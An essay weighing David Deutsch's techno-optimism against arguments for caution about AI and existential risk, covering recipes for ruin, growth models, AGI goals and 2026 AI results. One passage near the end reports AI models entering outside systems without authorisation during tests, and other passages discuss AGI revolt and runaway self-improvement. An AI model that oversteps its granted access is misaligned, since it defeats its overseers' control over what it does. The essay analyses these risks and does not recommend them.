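Nielsen calls a cheap, simple procedure by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity a "recipe for ruin". In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether any such recipes exist. Deutsch's momentous dichotomy applies to wrecking a civilisation as well as to curing a disease, so unless the laws of physics forbid a cheap way to wreck a civilisation, somebody with the right knowledge could do it.

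The dichotomy also implies that people could find a defence against any given recipe unless the laws of physics forbid one, which they might. Physicists have considered the possibility that empty space could collapse into a state of lower energy, with the change spreading at almost the speed of light, too fast for a warning to help. Nobody knows how to set off such a collapse, and it may be impossible, but it illustrates a recipe with no defence. People could survive such a recipe only by making sure that nobody ever used it. Deutsch could count the ability to do that as knowledge too, which would preserve his principle of optimism, but the knowledge people needed would then be how to restrain one another.

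A defence against most threats is possible, but the difficulty is developing it in time. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, after trials, when the disease had already killed more than 1.6 million people. Deutsch agrees that experiments "can't be done instantaneously", however fast anyone thinks. He said this to play down the idea of runaway AI, but it applies equally to vaccines.

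He could fairly object that the urn is misleading, because the danger of an invention depends on what people already know, while the colour of a ball is fixed. Smallpox was ruinous to the people of Easter Island but far less so to a vaccinated population. This is a good reason to want more knowledge, but it also means that the order of discoveries matters, which is the idea behind differential technological development.

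### Repeated risks of ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes a mathematical case for caution. It defines ruin as a loss from which no recovery is possible, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot keep playing. Even if a small chance of ruin looks acceptable once, people who keep taking it will eventually be ruined. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the probability of surviving *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*. That is about 90 per cent after 100 years, 37 per cent after 1,000 and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000.

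The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and declines smoothly, halving every century, the probability of surviving indefinitely is about 87 per cent. So the calculation is an argument against staying in danger, and it applies as much to a society that halts all research but keeps its nuclear missiles as to one that keeps inventing new weapons.

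Taleb and colleagues also argue that because ruin is permanent, its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. This argument is very close to the trap that Deutsch described to Pinker. It also fails in the same way as the strong precautionary rule, because it forbids every option if doing nothing also carries some chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating natural risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But the great majority of species died out during that time, even though life as a whole survived.

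Their proposal is narrower than one would expect from the mathematics, because they would apply the principle only to harm that could spread through the whole system and never be undone. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an accident stays local, and put severe limits on genetically modified crops, because plants spread. Their judgement about crops is hard to defend. They infer possible global ruin from the crops' spread and from what nobody knows about them, without explaining how modified maize would cause it. Their general advice is better. Progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes stay small, and they want innovators to keep them small. Deutsch has good reason to agree, because he believes that people progress by correcting mistakes, which they can do only if someone survives them.

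### How dangerous it is to stand still

In his TED talk, Deutsch uses a supernova and a list of extinct species to make standing still sound dangerous. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, put an upper limit on the natural part of that danger. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction had been as high as 1 in 14,000, the species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues found tighter limits by accepting a little less certainty, or by counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago.

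| Record of survival | Confidence | Natural extinction risk per year | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | Near certain | Below 1 in 14,000 | Below 0.14% |
| 200,000 years | Likely | Below 1 in 87,000 | Below 0.023% |
| 2 million years | Likely | Below 1 in 870,000 | Below 0.0023% |

Only survivors can look back at their record, so the record may understate the risks they faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways and found it small unless intelligent observers almost never evolve quickly, which they think implausible. Their limits also fit the extinction rates of other mammals. They cite an estimate that a supernova close enough to matter occurs once every 100 million years.

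A 20-year halt to all technological progress would thus add at most 0.14 percentage points to the risk of natural extinction, and that much only if the lost progress would have removed the risk entirely. This is a small increase to accept for avoiding a serious danger, but the halt would also cause deaths by cancelling research. About 60 million people die every year, or 1.2 billion in 20 years. If the cancelled research would have saved just one in a hundred of them, the halt would cause 12 million deaths. Nobody knows the right fraction. A halt to one technology would cause far fewer deaths than a general one, unless many cures depended on that technology.

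The figures also exclude the dangers people have created. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if such a war had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their highest limit for the yearly risk from natural causes. A society that stopped inventing things today would still have nuclear weapons, which is a much better argument against stopping than the danger of supernovae.

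### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned that argument into an economic model. In the model, the yearly chance that human activity causes a permanent catastrophe depends on the current level of technology. The sum of this risk over all future time is *X*, and the probability of surviving for good is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. If the yearly risk never falls far enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain, however fast technology advances. If it does eventually fall far enough, people have to get through a dangerous period, and advancing twice as fast through any part of it halves the time spent there and so halves the risk from that part.

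In the model, people also spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk first rises with technology and then declines as this spending grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a curve that economists use for inequality and pollution. Survival is possible in their main model only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough as people get richer.

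In their worked example, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the probability of long-term survival is 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that probability by about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing technology for 20 years would mean about a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe during the freeze, fourteen times the highest natural figure, and would lower the probability of long-term survival by about 1.3 points. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, since they took the 0.1 per cent from an earlier review of climate economics and chose some other values to make the curve easy to see.

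This is the best support for Deutsch's position, and it depends on three assumptions. One is that the danger comes from having a technology and not from inventing it. If each invention carries its own risk, like a draw from Bostrom's urn, then inventing faster may make no difference to the total risk, and stopping for good is safest. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, adds that faster growth makes inventing more dangerous if the risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiment (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, a business newsletter). There is then a safest speed, which stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk and, according to the abstract, "may easily be high".

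They also assume that everything speeds up together. In their example where it doesn't, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and the probability of survival drops to zero.

Finally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their main model that governments respond to risk as well as they can, given how much they care about the future. They cite other researchers who think real policy falls far short of this. They also warn against using the model to oppose regulation, because growth makes people safer in it largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. The model therefore supports Deutsch against a general halt, but gives him much less support against holding back one dangerous technology.

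### Weapons that buy time

The model leaves out who holds the technology, which matters a great deal to Deutsch. He claims that nuclear weapons in the right hands have provided "decades of leeway." He argues that open societies tolerate criticism, so they find their mistakes and invent things faster than their enemies do. While they stay ahead, they can deter hostile states until those states reform or collapse. In his view, slowing down would shrink the lead, because bad actors would not slow down too. Deutsch reminded Pinker that Japan had already made biological weapons during the Second World War and used them in China.

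The Cold War partly supports Deutsch's view. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and collapsed in 1991 without ever using one in war. But the American monopoly had lasted only four years, partly because spies passed on the design. After that, avoiding nuclear war depended on each side's fear of the other and, if Kennedy's odds were even roughly right, on luck.

Deterrence works on governments that have territory to lose and want to survive. It would do little to stop the 80 people in Deutsch's estimate. Pinker told him that nobody knows whether defenders will outsmart someone who uses AI to engineer a supervirus, and Deutsch replied that he totally agreed with Pinker's remarks. Nuclear weapons have stayed out of such people's hands mostly because enriched uranium is hard to make and fairly easy to guard. A recipe for ruin would be much harder to guard because, as Deutsch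 himself told Naval, information that contains knowledge is "more resilient than any physical object".

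## The argument applied to AI

Deutsch divides AI into two kinds. The first is a technology, and he told Pinker in late 2023 that the better it gets, the more he likes it. The second is AGI (artificial general intelligence), a program that could create new explanations as people do. He calls AGI "a wholly different type of technology" because it would be a person. He expects someone to build one eventually, but said he saw no sign of it on the horizon. Unlike Deutsch, people who want to slow AI down generally treat the first kind as an early stage of the second.

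### Tools, people and starships

Deutsch thinks that AI of the first kind needs only ordinary safety engineering. In the dialogue that Walker recorded, he compared it to driverless cars. People argue about how safe the cars must be, and once they settle on a standard, engineers build to it. Pinker added that most safety is part of what makes a machine useful at all. For example, carmakers fit a steering wheel so that the car can be driven, not as a safety measure.

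Deutsch bases his belief that AGI is possible on the theory of computation. A universal computer, given enough memory and time, can perform any computation that any physical object can perform. A brain is a physical object, so some program would do everything a brain does, though nobody yet knows how to write it. The same reasoning implies that an AGI could not understand anything that people are incapable of understanding, though it might think faster or remember more.

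Pinker doubted that anyone would want a single machine for everything, since specialised ones are much more efficient. Deutsch gave his washing machine as a counterexample. Fifty years ago, a circuit that could do nothing else would have controlled it, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers now program one of those instead.

Nobody knows how an AGI would work, so Deutsch compared an AGI safety researcher today to a starship safety researcher, who cannot know what might go wrong with a starship. But earlier in the same conversation he explained what might go wrong with AGI. In his view, forcing artificial people to perform computations would be slavery, and the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe is a slave revolt. His remedy is to give AGIs the means to join society, as children do. He said that on the brink of creating one it would be "imperative to tweak our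 laws", including those on education. This is safety research on a machine that nobody has designed, and it is also a precaution, since he wants the laws changed before any AGI has done harm. The research and the precaution both seem reasonable, but they undercut the starship comparison.

The comparison with children also has a weakness. Children differ from one another and take about twenty years to grow up, so when one turns out badly, the others do not have the same fault. But anyone with the right computers could copy an AGI thousands of times, and each copy would have the same faults.

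Pinker also asked how anyone could know that such a machine felt anything, and suggested that feeling might depend on what a brain is made of. Deutsch replied that a computer can also simulate the brain's chemistry. He thinks a person whose neurons were replaced one at a time with silicon chips would not notice, and that believing otherwise means believing in a mind separate from the physical world. Pinker answered that outsiders might see no difference even if, for the person, it had been like falling asleep and never waking up. Their disagreement affects how wrong it would be to enslave an AGI, but a machine that felt nothing might still revolt.

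### Whether a creative mind can have fixed goals

Pinker's main objection was that intelligence does not determine what its owner wants, a point he traced to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Writers on AI call this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker found it reassuring because, if engineers choose a machine's goals, they can build one that invents medicines and does not want to be free. Many AI safety researchers find it alarming because engineers might choose badly or fail to give the machine the goals they chose.

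Deutsch answered that "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient". Nobody can predict what knowledge a problem will need, as the case of uranium and electricity showed, so a machine that cannot think certain thoughts will eventually get stuck. Pinker accepted this for knowledge but asked why it should be true of goals. Deutsch replied that a machine looking for ways to generate electricity in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight. Choosing requires values, and the machine would have to be able to change them when they didn't lead to a solution.

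That proves less than he needs. An engineer who gives up on batteries and turns to sunlight has changed a smaller aim to serve the same larger one. A machine could change all its smaller aims this way and never question the largest. Creative people can also work under orders. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led the design of a successful Soviet bomber while he was a prisoner of the secret police. Deutsch could reply, probably correctly, that Tupolev obeyed only because he had no choice. But a creative mind with its own goals, held in check by guards who may fail, is very close to what AI safety researchers fear.

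Deutsch's followers argue that no mind would have permanently bad goals. They rely on his view that morality is a kind of knowledge, so a mind that keeps improving its explanations will improve its values too. *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* (2025), an essay on the blog Deep Dish, argues that science and the abolition of slavery advanced at the same time because the same kind of thinking produced both. It concludes that a machine cleverer than people would not turn the universe into paperclips, as in the well-known scenario, just because someone had told it to make them. The essay also reports a good objection from the blog's readers, who point out that humans have worked on morality for millennia and are still capable of great evil. Even if all minds converge on good values, a powerful one could do enormous damage on the way.

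The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to the division between AI and AGI. Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained, and that a mind either has this ability or lacks it. In *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022), Patel argued that this view cannot explain "why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". If intelligence comes in degrees, AI systems could gradually reach and then surpass the human level. Patel also interviewed Deutsch and asked him about the heritability of intelligence, twins separated at birth and whether animals have a limited form of creativity.

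Deutsch's theory can account for clever animals. If genes contain knowledge, evolution could have made animals clever without their having to explain anything. He can account for differences between people by saying that they share one basic ability but use it differently, much as two computers can run the same programs at different speeds. But this answer removes most of the reassurance about AGI. If universal explainers can differ as much as people do, an AGI could be a universal explainer and still be far ahead of everybody in practice.

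Deutsch expects slow experiments to hold an AGI back, because it could not improve its own hardware without doing science. He therefore considers runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could become all-powerful over a weekend, but a weaker objection to improvements in software, where the experiments are themselves computations. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a follow-up to the essay, reconsiders the bottleneck and doubts it on Popper's own principles. If knowledge comes from guessing and criticising, a fast mind that had read every book could do a great deal of both before it needed a laboratory.

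### Who uses the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) names both Deutsch and Buckminster Fuller among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. As 404 Media reported, Andreessen lists "existential risk", the precautionary principle and "risk management" among the ideas hostile to progress, and calls impeding AI "a form of murder". He also writes that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, though historians usually trace it to West German air pollution policy in the early 1970s.

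Deutsch shares Andreessen's hostility to precaution and his faith that knowledge can solve the problems it creates, but the accusation of murder is Andreessen's addition. Delaying AI could cause deaths by delaying cures. But if that makes the people who delay it murderers, then the people who hurry it are also murderers whenever someone dies in an accident that a delay would have prevented. Deutsch does not equate delay with murder, and he accepted that a moratorium on some virus research might be justified.

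*Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* borrows from Deutsch more carefully. Its author had worried about AI since reading Bostrom around 2016, but became much less worried because of Deutsch's idea that creating explanations is a distinct ability which present systems lack. The essay adds a theory of agency from recent biology, in which living things act to keep quantities such as blood pressure within limits because otherwise they die. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, so on this theory it cannot want anything. The essay still warns that AI could make malicious people much more capable, perhaps helping them make biological weapons.

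The essay credits its interest in agency to Sarah Constantin, who has changed her mind about AI. In *Rethinking AI*, she no longer believes that machine learning lacks the special ingredient of human intelligence, and she expects the industry to build real minds sooner or later. Deep Dish's position has changed too. The follow-up keeps Deutsch's idea of universal explainers but accepts that thinking at computer speed might make an AGI a far greater threat than any human child. Citing Taleb on ruin, it concludes that "it's totally reasonable to be cautious this one time", and it now favors very capable tools and, for now, no AGI. A reader can therefore accept most of Deutsch's account of what an AGI would be and still want people to put off building one.

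Other admirers use his point that nobody can predict discoveries to dismiss forecasts that AGI is near. The same point works against forecasts that AGI is far away, including Deutsch's own guess that it will not come for "a very long time yet". Some of these admirers add that regulation mostly protects large AI companies from new competitors. That may be true, but it is an economic claim and does not follow from Deutsch's theory of knowledge.

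Deutsch regards the request for a probability of doom as a trap. He told Pinker that such a number is about the contents of a person's brain, and that it would be better to discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular kind of machine. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open what a government should do while nobody knows whether anyone will build such a machine.

### Quantum gravity and the proofs of 2026

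On stage in Berlin in September 2025, the publisher Mathias Döpfner asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about his favourite book. Altman named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Döpfner then surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford. Altman proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum physics, and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

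Windows Central, reporting the exchange, objected that a machine might solve quantum gravity without mastering other subjects. This objection would not trouble Deutsch, because he thinks a mind able to create one such explanation can in principle create any.

The part of the test in which an AI explains its choices matters more to Deutsch. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that people know one another to be general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations". But a chatbot will give a plausible story about its reasoning whenever someone asks for one. To apply the test, people would need a way to check that the story was true, and his remarks do not include one.

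Deutsch returned to the subject in a February 2026 interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. The host describes him as believing that AGIs will pose "no greater risk than humans". This is only modestly reassuring, because humans have done serious harm. More than an hour of the conversation is about morality, including whether AGIs and people would come to share the same values.

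Mathematics provides striking recent evidence. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was proved using AI. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025. In *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic announced an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem. An Anthropic model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

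*Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* predicted that, before AGI, there would be no leaps to something wholly new "without a human in the loop". That prediction now looks wrong, and Deutsch's division looks harder to defend. When Pinker called ChatGPT creative, Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. But refuting an assumption that a whole field relied on is a much larger achievement than producing a new number.

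Deutsch could reply that people had already posed these problems, some of them generations ago, and that a computer can check a proof. A machine can therefore try many approaches and keep whatever works, without ever choosing a motivation. On that view the systems are still tools. But it also means that tools can do much of what once seemed to need a creative person, which makes it harder to be relaxed about them.

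Other evidence fits Deutsch's argument better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports tests of six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. For Popper and Deutsch, knowledge grows by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and most of these weaknesses are failures to criticise. In mathematics, an external proof checker can supply some of the criticism.

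Many human researchers have the same faults, though, and Deutsch counts them all as universal explainers. Judging by the proofs and Epoch AI's results together, the ability seems more likely to be growing unevenly than to be absent, which is closer to Patel's view than to Deutsch's.

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that their AI models had entered real outside systems without authorisation during tests. Deutsch's tool category covers this up to a point, because engineers can look for the fault without supposing that the models wanted freedom. But he and Pinker discussed tools like cars and bicycle tyres, which are dangerous when they fail. An agent can be dangerous even when it completes its task, if it does so in a way that nobody approved. Deutsch describes obedient machines that cannot create and creative ones that will not obey. Evidently a machine can overstep its instructions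 without being a person, and making such a machine safe is harder than the "boring" problem he described to Pinker.

### Faster discovery with obedient machines

Nielsen (2026) makes an argument that would apply even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. It appears in the statement that replaced *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a textbook he wrote between 2011 and 2015. He took the book down in November 2026 because he did not want to help train people for work that he thinks endangers everyone.

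Nielsen asks readers to suppose that AI makes technology advance a hundred times faster while social defences improve at the old speed. It would be as if all the technological problems of the twentieth century had arrived in 1901, including the hydrogen bomb, biological weapons, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. An equally difficult set would arrive in 1902, and another in 1903. People have dealt well with some of the real problems, but they needed decades to build the institutions and reach the agreements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a milder version, in which a century of discoveries takes a decade.

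He thinks that alignment, or making each AI system behave as intended, does not solve this problem and may worsen it by making the products easier to sell. The danger is that nature may contain recipes for ruin, and it makes no difference whether people or machines use them. Defence can also cost far more than attack. A match costs about a cent, while protection against fire costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. People live with that imbalance, but they have had thousands of years to get used to fire, and one match cannot burn down every city.

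This is a more serious challenge to Deutsch than the fear of rebellious machines, because it requires only that AI be a tool. His best answer is that AI speeds up defence as well. A system that could help someone design a virus could also help others design a vaccine, and far more people want the vaccine. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, called a similar reply the best sceptical response. In it, governments control the equipment for making viruses, someone screens orders for dangerous genetic sequences, the police and intelligence agencies do their usual work, and superhuman AI helps all of them. Nielsen granted that solving problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, with exceptions such as asbestos and leaded petrol. But he thinks it works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and nothing guarantees that defending against a weapon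 will be as easy as making it.

Deutsch could also dispute the hundredfold figure. If experiments limit the pace of discovery, weapons and biology will not advance nearly that fast, and attackers will have to wait for results too. But the limit slows defenders more, because a vaccine maker has to run trials, build factories and reach billions of people, while a person who releases a virus does not have to prove that it is safe. AI will help defenders most when a remedy is hard to find but quick to apply, as with a software flaw that a company can repair overnight. It will help less where governments have to agree. Thirteen years passed between the chemists' warning about CFCs and the treaty, and faster chemistry would have saved only some of those years. Deutsch's answer works in such cases only if AI also speeds up diplomacy.
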